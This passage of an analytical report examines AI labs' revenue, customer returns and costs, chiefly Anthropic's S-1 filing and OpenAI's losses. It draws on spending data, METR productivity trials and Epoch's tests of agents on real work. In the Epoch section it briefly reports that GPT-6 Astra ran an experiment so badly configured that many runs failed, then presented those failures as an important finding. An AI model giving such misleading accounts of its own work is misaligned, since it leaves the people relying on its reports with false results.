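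Dollars are the best of the three measures for judging a lab's revenue. Company counts better show how widely a product has spread, but they can stay nearly flat even when existing customers spend much more. OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter of 2026, while the share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI rose only from 39.5% in June to 40.6% in September.

### Earlier estimates against the filing

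Anthropic's S-1 and its November amendment made it possible to test outsiders' estimates. The most detailed forecasts were PitchBook's, published in June. The table also includes a claim about Anthropic's largest customers from PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. The filed figures are those given earlier from Sacra and press reports.

| Subject | Outside estimate | Filed figures |
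|---|---|---|
| Net revenue retention | 140% to 170% (PitchBook) | about 900% |
| Revenue in 2026 | $35 billion to $44 billion (PitchBook) | $33.2 billion by the end of September |
| Gross margin, second quarter | about 44% (PitchBook) | serving customers took about 15% of first-half revenue |
| Revenue from businesses | 80% (PitchBook) | about 80% from businesses paying by use, first half |
| Cursor and GitHub Copilot | close to a quarter of revenue (PYMNTS) | top five customers together about 25% over nine months |

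PitchBook was right about the share of revenue from businesses but much too cautious about growth. For Anthropic's revenue to fall within PitchBook's range, the company would have to earn less than $11 billion in the fourth quarter, after nearly $17 billion in the third. The range was low even by what was known in June, when Anthropic expected to reach a run rate of $50 billion by the end of the month. Staying at that level would have brought revenue for the year to about $41 billion, so PitchBook was in effect assuming that growth would almost stop.

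PitchBook got gross margin wrong for a different reason. It started from a projection that Anthropic would spend 56 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, and treated the other 44 cents as gross profit. But most of that compute goes to developing future models, a cost that gross margin excludes. PitchBook's analyst repeated the 44% figure in an interview with Morningstar shortly before the filing and said that Anthropic needed a margin closer to 70%. The cost of serving customers reported in the filing suggests that Anthropic had already passed 70%, unless its other direct costs are large.

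The claim about Cursor and GitHub Copilot was probably out of date. According to Sacra, no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the two together could have provided at most 20%.

Emarketer's forecast for Claude also looks low, though the filing doesn't prove it. The forecast is 5.4% of US internet users, or about 16 million people if the country has roughly 300 million, including those who pay nothing. Anthropic had about 40 million paying customers worldwide over the twelve months to September. Some of those customers are small businesses, but the number is still hard to reconcile with an Emarketer analyst's claim that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

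PitchBook could have estimated retention better by combining payment records with reported revenue. Ramp found that Anthropic's share of businesses quadrupled in the year to April 2026, and Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was 14.7 times that of a year earlier. Dividing the revenue growth by the customer growth suggests that the average customer was spending about 3.7 times as much. That would imply retention of about 370%, and probably more, because new customers usually start small and lower the average. The method is rough, since Ramp covers only American businesses and its own customer base was changing. The result is still less than half the filed figure, but much closer to it than PitchBook's estimate.

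Ramp's data also put the two labs in the right order. Anthropic passed OpenAI in Ramp's count in April, the first month of the quarter in which its revenue overtook OpenAI's. Ramp's record on the slowdown that followed is more mixed. In its reports on July and August, Kharazian warned that businesses were reaching a limit on AI spending, and the November amendment confirmed that Anthropic's growth had dropped sharply in the third quarter. But one of the main pieces of evidence for the warning was that spending per employee among the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp has since revised the August figure to $8,568, which is higher than the original July figure.

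## Judging whether customers get their money's worth

Ramp's data measure what companies spend on AI, but a company can spend a lot before it knows whether the work is worth the money. Some of a lab's revenue comes from trials that will end, from curiosity, or from employers who press their staff to use AI as much as possible. If a manager ranks teams by the tokens they use, a team can climb the ranking by running an agent on a pointless task, and the lab earns as much from that as from useful work. The team has no reason to keep running the agent once the manager drops the ranking.

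Customers who have measured a benefit larger than their bill have a reason to renew even when budgets tighten. That benefit is hard to measure in programming, where the labs earn much of their money. *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* (Shore, 2026) defines productivity as the value a team produces divided by the money it spends. Speed is only one component, since a team that finishes features twice as fast gains little if nobody wants them. Even speed has no objective measure, because features and bugs vary so much in size.

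### Uber and other limits on spending

In April 2026 Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the company had already spent its AI budget for the year. According to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026), this was the budget for AI coding tools. Uber had encouraged its roughly 5,000 engineers to use products such as Claude Code and ranked teams by usage on an internal leaderboard.

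On a podcast in May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said he had asked senior engineers how many shelved projects had gone ahead because of Claude Code. "That link is not there yet," he said, according to the transcript Willison published. He thought Uber might be shipping more, but found it very hard to connect usage statistics to a result such as 25% more useful features for consumers. Without a direct link, he said, the spending becomes harder to justify. The IET reported that he also expected Uber to start weighing the cost of tokens against headcount.

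On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber was giving every employee a separate spending limit of $1,500 a month for each agentic coding tool. The company had introduced the limits over the previous few months.

Much of the press treated this as a failure. In this view, the leaderboard produced usage for its own sake, executives couldn't find the benefit, and the company then cut back. If many other customers did the same, part of the labs' growth in early 2026 came from tokens that nobody needed.

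Willison and Evans saw strong demand instead. Uber would have set its 2026 budget in 2025, before coding agents worked well, so an overrun was unsurprising. The cap is also fairly generous, since Willison's token use for one month would have stayed under it on both of his tools. If all 5,000 engineers reached the cap on two tools, Uber would pay $180 million a year, a little under 5% of its research and development spending at the first quarter's rate.

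Uber's later behaviour fits the second reading better. In August, Naga wrote that four times as many employees were using frontier AI tools and that each token now cost less. Uber had made more use of prompt caching (storing text a model has already processed so that it needn't process it again), changed the default model settings and let engineers see what they were spending. But Naga did not say whether Uber's total use had gone up or down, as Rogelberg (2026) points out in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. Macdonald's remark is still a real problem for the optimists, although he was describing a failure to measure the benefit rather than a measurement that found none.

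Amazon withdrew an internal leaderboard that had encouraged heavier AI use, while Salesforce increased its AI budget tenfold, according to Evans. Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May and moving engineers to its own GitHub Copilot tool. A reporter at The Verge heard that it did so partly to save money before the end of the financial year. Microsoft sells a competing product, so its decision is weak evidence of whether Claude Code was worth the price.

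Savings per token don't necessarily reduce the labs' sales. Rogelberg cites a brief from the consulting firm Bain & Company that found token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%. Half the price for 5.5 times the tokens means 2.75 times the spending. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. The effect held in 2025, when many companies were only starting to use agents, but it may be weaker among customers who already use them heavily.

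### Two surveys of returns

Bain also surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about what they had gained from AI. It concluded that "the value didn't arrive", and 40% of the companies reported cost savings below 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*.

That 40% is better evidence that large savings were uncommon than that customers were losing money. A company that saves 8% on a $10 million support operation gains $800,000 a year, which is an excellent result if the AI costs $200,000 and a terrible one if it costs $2 million. Savings alone therefore don't show whether the AI was worth its price. The figure also leaves out companies that used AI to produce more instead of spending less, which is what most software teams hope to do. Bain advises companies on adopting AI and has published work jointly with OpenAI, so it has reasons both to point out disappointing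 projects and to believe they can be fixed.

In *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a more influential report from MIT's Project NANDA, Challapally, Pease and colleagues stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

The report's figures don't support the usual newspaper version of this finding, that 95% of pilots fail. About 60% of organisations had looked into tools built or adapted for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, one in four succeeded. Most pilots still produced no return, but a 75% failure rate is much less surprising for experimental software.

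Critics also pointed out that people who attend conferences and agree to interviews are not a representative sample, and that the team judged success largely from what users and executives said, not from company accounts. A project that needed more than a few months to pay off would count as a failure. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, the kind of system the report recommended. About 40% of organisations had deployed general chatbots, far more than had deployed custom tools. The research ended in mid-2025, before the coding agents behind most of the labs' recent growth became reliable, so it is a poor guide to whether customers in 2026 will keep paying.

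### Trials with programmers

Surveys depend on what people believe about their own work, and a trial can test those beliefs. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has run two trials with experienced open-source programmers. In the first, between February and June 2025, sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

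The result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code very well, and is now mainly of historical interest. The gap between what those people believed and what was measured still matters, because many companies judge their AI tools by asking employees.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

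| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, and METR thinks the estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred some people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to correct for the missing people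 and tasks. It raised the estimated overall speed-up from 6% to about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high.

Programmers who refuse paid work because it means giving up AI are unlikely to stop using it voluntarily. But their employers pay for it, and need it to increase output, not just make programmers happier.

AI can speed up work more than it increases the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard far faster than before, though the dashboard isn't important to the project.

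If all the extra work had been useful, working three times as fast would have produced 200% more value. Respondents reported 40% to 100% more, so their answers imply that only a fifth to a half of the extra work was useful. These figures are rough and come from volunteers, and METR suspects that the answers about value are too high as well. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

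### What the newest agents can do

Agents have improved a great deal since the second trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the benefit of upgrading from one model to another. It also used a single task with a clear score, which suits AI better than most work does.

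Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested models on its employees' ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

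That doesn't mean they had done 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee has to notice the mistake and rerun the experiment, which may take more time than the agent saved. But Epoch had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

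Newer models have not changed the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability, so leading on benchmarks still doesn't guarantee that a customer can hand a job over to the model.

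The Remote Labor Index shows a similar result for paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps. Human judges decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. Progress has been fast, but a customer who bought Fable 5 to replace freelancers would still have had to reject about five projects in six.

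These tests demand more than most buyers need. An agent that fails to replace an employee can still save that employee several hours a week. Anthropic's own researchers are one example. METR studied them for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). And Anthropic doesn't pay retail prices for Claude, so the same gain could be worse value for a customer.

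Price matters more as the best models become more expensive. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) argues that Fable 5.2 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

### A break-even example

Willison compared Uber's cap on token spending with engineers' pay, assuming that each engineer uses two tools. The cap then comes to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median package for Uber's software engineers in the United States.

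Suppose the employer values an hour of the engineer's time at what it pays for that hour. It breaks even when

share of working time saved × share of saved time that becomes useful output = token bill ÷ pay

The second share is below 100% because people spend some of the time they save on correcting the agent's mistakes, waiting for colleagues or building things of little value. The table shows how much working time the tools must save at three levels of spending. The highest level, $10,200 a month, is the median spending per employee among the top 1% of firms in Ramp's October data.

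| Share of saved time that becomes useful | $1,000 a month | $3,000 a month | $10,200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 11% | 37% |
| 75% | 5% | 15% | 49% |
| 50% | 7% | 22% | 74% |
| 25% | 15% | 44% | impossible |

At Uber's cap, the tools have to save 35 hours in a 160-hour month if half the saved time becomes useful, and 70 hours if only a quarter does. At $10,200, no saving would be large enough if only a quarter became useful. However, some of the firms that spend this much probably build the models into products they sell, and should compare the bill with sales instead of pay.

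Engineers also do much besides coding. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, the 18% saving among METR's returning developers would free only 9% of the working month. That time would be worth less than $3,000 of tokens even if all of it were useful, though it would cover $1,000 of tokens if at least 40% were. If newer agents double the speed of coding, they free 25% of the month, which covers the $3,000 bill once 44% of that time becomes useful. METR's survey suggests that between 20% and 50% of freed time does, so the tokens may or may not be worth their price for an engineer who spends up to the cap.

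This method slightly understates the benefit, because the engineer also has AI during the hours it frees. METR (2026) gives a formula for the increase in total output:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is how many times faster coding becomes, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. With β = 0.5 and g = 2, output rises by 33% if the engineer needs coding and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), and by 50% if extra code is a good substitute (σ = 2). With σ = 0, even infinitely fast coding could only double output, because the other half of the job would take as long as before.

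The answer depends on salary as much as on speed. For a programmer who earns $5,000 a month, the same $3,000 bill is 60% of salary and would be very hard to recover. But employers pay Anthropic less than $75 a month on average for each Enterprise user who doesn't write code. For someone earning $5,000 a month, that is less than 1.5% of salary, or less than two and a half hours of useful time a month. Office agents therefore have to do very little to justify today's average bill, but they would have to do much more to justify one as large as a programmer's.

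A customer can also get good value overall and still cut its spending. Suppose an engineer's first $1,000 of tokens saves 40 hours a month, the second $1,000 saves ten and the third saves three, and half of the saved time goes to useful work. At about $172 an hour, those savings are worth $3,440, $860 and about $260. Together they exceed the full $3,000 bill, but the employer would be nearly $900 a month better off if it stopped at $1,000. The lab would then lose two-thirds of its revenue from a satisfied customer. Companies that track usage can find those low-value tokens and stop paying for them.

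## Working out whether sales cover costs

Customers can get good value from a lab that loses money serving them. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its operating loss grew to $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, even though its sales jumped. Anthropic lost $0.6 billion on much higher sales. To see whether a lab makes money on its products, an analyst has to separate the cost of answering today's requests from the cost of developing future models.

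### Building a lab's income statement

An income statement starts with revenue and subtracts costs to get a profit or loss. Suppose a lab earns $100 million in a quarter. It spends $30 million on inference for paying users and $15 million for free users. It also spends $40 million on training and research compute, $15 million on staff, and $10 million on sales and marketing. Its costs total $110 million, so it makes an operating loss of $10 million.

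Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, but labs can disagree about which costs are direct.

| Costs subtracted before gross margin | Gross margin | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | 70% | $10 million |
| Inference for all users | 55% | $10 million |
| Inference for all users, training and research compute | 15% | $10 million |

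A lab with $100 million in revenue can raise its gross margin by 15 points, without reducing its total costs, by counting $15 million spent on free users as marketing instead of a direct cost. This is reasonable if people try the free version and then subscribe. It is harder to defend once the lab sells advertisements to free users, because their requests then help to produce revenue.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 list $7.5 billion as cost of revenue, which gives a gross margin of 43%. Sacra gives a margin of 33% and puts inference alone at $8.4 billion. If both sources are right, OpenAI recorded at least $0.9 billion of inference under some other heading. That may well have been inference for free users.

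### Anthropic's costs

Anthropic's filing groups costs by what the company bought. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, $3.15 billion on staff, and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Other operating costs were about $1.7 billion.

Much of Anthropic's sales spending is the share that cloud companies keep of what they sell for it. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of first-half revenue, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). If reporting revenue net of the cloud companies' share would reduce it by 6% to 10%, they kept between $1.0 billion and $1.6 billion, or roughly a third to a half of Anthropic's sales spending.

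Press accounts give conflicting figures for compute costs in the first half. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure for future models, a total of $12.1 billion. But according to Sacra, the amended filing lists compute and infrastructure costs of $18.808 billion for the first nine months and $9.863 billion for the third quarter. That leaves $8.945 billion for the first half, which agrees with Franzen's account.

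The $9.7 billion must therefore include more than compute. It is probably Anthropic's total spending on research and development, including researchers' pay. If serving customers took $2.4 billion of compute, about $6.5 billion of compute was left for research, and the other $3.2 billion of research and development spending would have gone on people, data and similar costs.

Subtracting one period from another gives all three quarters of 2026:

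| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.39 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Other operating costs | $3.01 billion | $5.03 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

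*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls the measure in the last row compute efficiency. It had improved substantially before the third quarter. Parekh (2026) calculates in *AI* that the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar it earned in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents.

### Why the compute ratio is not a gross margin

At a ratio of 1.72, a lab spends 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. That compute figure includes training and research, so treating the remaining 42 cents as a gross margin of 42% would repeat PitchBook's mistake. The ratio falls whenever a lab trains a larger model, even if it earns as much as before on every sale. The ratio also excludes direct costs other than compute, such as customer support and payment fees.

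The accounts put Anthropic's gross margin before those other costs between 45% and 85%. It would be 45% if Anthropic had used all its first-half compute to serve customers, and 85% if serving them had cost only $2.4 billion.

The top of that range may be too high. Before the filing, Futurum Group reported that Anthropic's gross margin was roughly 50% and that the company had projected 77% by 2028. A jump to 85% within months is possible, given how quickly revenue outgrew compute, but the $2.4 billion may leave out some of the cost of running models, such as the cost of free use.

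In its amended filing, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' gifts to charity. The short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts.

Anthropic would have avoided the operating loss if the same $5.0 billion of capacity had cost 11% less. To keep the compute ratio at 2.08, the capacity would have had to cost about a third less. If the actual short-term premium is smaller than that, some of the ratio's decline has another cause, such as heavier research or lower prices.

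Renting at short notice can still make sense, because a lab without enough compute has to turn paying customers away. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace the expensive capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure comes online. Until then, fast growth is expensive. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute costs by $4.3 billion.

### A $104 billion loss with money coming in

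Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, more than three times its revenue, but almost none of that loss came from running the business.

| Nine months to September 2026 | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −$1.26 billion |
| Changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments | −$94.32 billion |
| Other items, net | −$8.46 billion |
| Net loss | −$104.04 billion |

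A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and can convert the loan into ten million shares. If the share price rises from $10 to $30, the value of those shares rises from $100 million to $300 million. If the company records the note at fair value, meaning its current market worth, it must then report a debt of $300 million and a loss of $200 million, even though it has paid out no cash.

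Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, so the charges were very large. An investor's gain is a charge for the issuer, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, primarily from its Anthropic shares.

Most of the other items also come from fair-value accounting. Parekh lists an $8.8 billion first-half expense on agreements to sell notes, which interest on Anthropic's cash partly offset.

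These losses reflect a real cost to existing shareholders, who in the example gave up shares now worth $30 for $10. But the losses measure the rise in the company's value, not whether its sales cover its costs. A fall in the share price would produce a paper profit, and the losses stop once the notes become ordinary shares.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months. Some of its operating costs, including pay in shares and the matched donations, use no cash. Timing also raised the figure. A lab can collect cash in September for a service the customer will use in December, before it records the revenue. It can also record a cost in September and pay the supplier in December. Franzen reports that Anthropic credits part of the first-half improvement to the timing of receipts and payments. That part could reverse if growth slowed and bills came due.

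Anthropic also earned $1.1 billion in interest in the first half, when it had an operating loss of $0.7 billion. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, therefore jokes that the company is "a bank with a money-losing AI side gig". All of that loss came in the first quarter, so the joke was already slightly out of date, but he is right that the interest will disappear as Anthropic spends its cash.

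### What adjusted operating income leaves out

Anthropic's adjusted operating income excludes pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity. On this measure, its operating margin fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Its third-quarter profit was about $2.5 billion, compared with the $567 million loss under standard accounting rules. The donation charge accounts for $2.0 billion of the roughly $3.1 billion difference, and pay in shares presumably accounts for most of the rest.

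Excluding the donation charge makes sense because it has little to do with selling AI. Excluding share-based pay is more questionable, because labs use shares to hire researchers who would otherwise want more cash, and issuing those shares leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. If only the donation charge is excluded, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8% of revenue, the same margin it reported for the second quarter.

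### OpenAI's third quarter

金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report based on investor documents. According to that report, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while its adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109%.

OpenAI's loss could grow while its margin improved because the margin is the loss divided by revenue. Its adjusted costs rose by 24%, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, and its revenue rose by nearly 50%. In dollars, however, costs rose by $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. A company whose costs are twice its revenue needs revenue to grow about twice as fast as costs, in percentage terms, to keep its loss steady.

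The first quarter makes the improvement look smaller. OpenAI then had an operating loss of $9.3 billion, including more than $2.3 billion of pay in shares, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* (2026). If its adjusted figure leaves out only that pay, the year looks like this:

| OpenAI, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
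| Adjusted operating costs | about $12.7 billion | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | about $7.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted margin | about −123% | −150% | −109% |

The second quarter was unusually bad, so some of the later improvement was a recovery. Including $2.6 billion of pay in shares raises the third-quarter operating loss to about $13.5 billion, or 135% of revenue. Anthropic's equivalent loss, including the donation charge, was 3% of revenue.

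Reporting revenue on a net basis makes OpenAI's adjusted margin look worse. On a gross basis, revenue would be about $14 billion and the adjusted margin would be −78%, but the loss would still be $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal concluded that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

Flat sales in the autumn make that more worrying. At the $50 billion run rate reported for November, OpenAI takes in about $12.5 billion a quarter. With that revenue, it would lose $8.4 billion in a quarter if its adjusted costs stayed at the third-quarter level, and $13.5 billion if they rose by another 24%.

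OpenAI seems to be earning more on its sales, as its gross margin rose from 33% to 39% in the first quarter. That puts its direct costs for the quarter at about $3.5 billion. At that rate, OpenAI spends a little over $15 a year on each of the 900 million weekly users it had in February. Most free users cost less than this average, which includes business traffic and subscribers who use the product heavily. But advertising brings in less than $3 a year per free user, so it would cover the cost of a free user only if that cost were less than a fifth of the average.

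### The 2025 accounts

OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts break down its spending in more detail. RTTNews and TechSpot report the main items, and the "other" row is the remainder.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 57% |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 147% |
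| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 44% |
| Other | $0.91 billion | $1.58 billion | 12% |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 160% |

Research was by far the largest cost, but OpenAI would still have lost about $1.7 billion in 2025 if it had spent nothing on research and kept the same sales. Without its research spending, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, if the $9.7 billion is the full amount.

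About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of all its costs, went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its owners.

OpenAI's net loss rose from $5.09 billion in 2024 to $38.5 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Where's Your Ed At, 2026), the article in which Ed Zitron revealed the figures. The accounts show that the operating loss grew much less, to about 2.4 times its 2024 size, which is why TechSpot calls the net loss somewhat misleading.

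Cape Fear Advisors gives a 2025 net loss of $60.4 billion, which may measure something different. Zitron describes the 2024 figure as the loss "attributable to the company", a phrase accountants use for the loss after subtracting other owners' share. Both sources agree on the operating loss, which is more useful here.

### Can each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a lab's annual accounts can make a good business look bad. In a 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, he described a lab that trains a model each year and sells it the next. He used round numbers and assumed that inference costs would not change the conclusion.

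| Amodei's example | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the previous year's model | none | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Cost of training the next model | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Company's result | −$100 million | −$800 million | −$8 billion |

The lab's losses grow every year, but each model it has sold earned twice what it cost to train. Amodei suggested thinking of each model as a separate company. On that view, the lab is making a series of profitable investments, each much larger than the last.

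If a model costs *c* to train, earns *r* times that amount after inference, and the next one costs *g* times as much, the company's result for the year is

(*r* − *g*) × *c*

In Amodei's example, *r* is 2 and *g* is 10, so the company loses eight times the cost of the model it is selling. It becomes profitable when *g* falls below 2. His argument therefore holds only if each model earns back its cost and the growth in training costs eventually slows without driving customers away.

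Epoch AI tested the first condition in a 2026 study of GPT-5, using press reports on OpenAI's finances. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only about four months in 2025. Epoch estimated that it brought in roughly $6 billion in that time, leaving a gross profit of about $3 billion after the cost of inference. That did not cover the around $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research in the four months before the launch.

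If GPT-5 had kept earning gross profit at the same rate, it would have repaid the research costs in a little under seven months and looked like a very good investment after a year. On gross profit, then, it failed to recover those costs because of its short life. But once Epoch also subtracted staff and marketing, GPT-5 made a small loss before any research costs, and a longer life wouldn't have helped unless revenue grew faster than those expenses.

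GPT-5's successors probably used some of the same research, so assigning all of it to one model is a little harsh. Comparing whole years reduces that problem. At a 33% gross margin, OpenAI made $4.3 billion in gross profit in 2025, or 55% of its 2024 research spending. If its margin stays at 39% and fourth-quarter sales match the November run rate, it will make about $13.6 billion in 2026, or 71% of its 2025 research spending. OpenAI is getting closer to Amodei's first condition but still doesn't meet it.

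Anthropic's sales probably cover its costs. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September provided more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $13.6 billion. The table compares that with the $9.7 billion spent on research in the first half, on the assumption that sales and partnerships still take 20% of revenue, as they did in that half.

| Share of revenue spent on serving customers | Left from the new models each quarter | Time to repay the research |
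|---|---|---|
| 15% | $8.8 billion | 3.3 months |
| 30% | $6.8 billion | 4.3 months |
| 45% | $4.7 billion | 6.1 months |

Even if the new models last only six months, they repay the cost of the research unless serving customers takes nearly 45% of revenue. In the third quarter, that share would have been more than three-quarters of Anthropic's compute spending. The research and the models match only approximately, because some of the first-half work was for later models and some earlier work contributed to these.

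Sceptics mostly object to the second condition. Zitron has long argued that training never ends, so a lab should treat it as an ordinary running cost rather than an investment. Kedrosky describes Anthropic as "continually renewing its product and trying to earn its costs again", and expects premium prices to fall as models become more alike. Lorica, who views Anthropic more favourably, also thinks it can't easily slow down, because cutting research might raise margins for a while but would give competitors an opening.

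This objection is stronger than Amodei's example suggests. If customers leave within months of a rival releasing a better model, the next model is part of the cost of keeping them, and a lab has to count that cost when judging its business. OpenAI's accounts support Zitron on this point. Its research spending grew about two and a half times in 2025, while its gross profit had not yet covered the previous year's research spending.

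Anthropic's second quarter is the best evidence against the sceptics, because the company made an operating profit after paying for research on its next models, even without Amodei's way of counting. The margin for error is small, though. Anthropic's compute bill rose by 78% in the third quarter, and with no further growth in sales, another rise of 15% would have wiped out the $1.4 billion it made before the donation charge.

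## Comparing projected revenue with computing commitments

Anthropic has contracted for far more computing capacity than it uses today. By 2 November 2026, its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, according to Sacra, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times the company's annualised third-quarter revenue. To judge whether customers will pay for this capacity, an analyst has to compare signed contracts with projected sales.

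### Why labs sign years ahead

Data centres take years to build, and lenders want to see a tenant before they finance one. Cape Fear Advisors lists a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, which the owner disclosed in a July 2026 filing. Capacity bought at short notice is also expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter.

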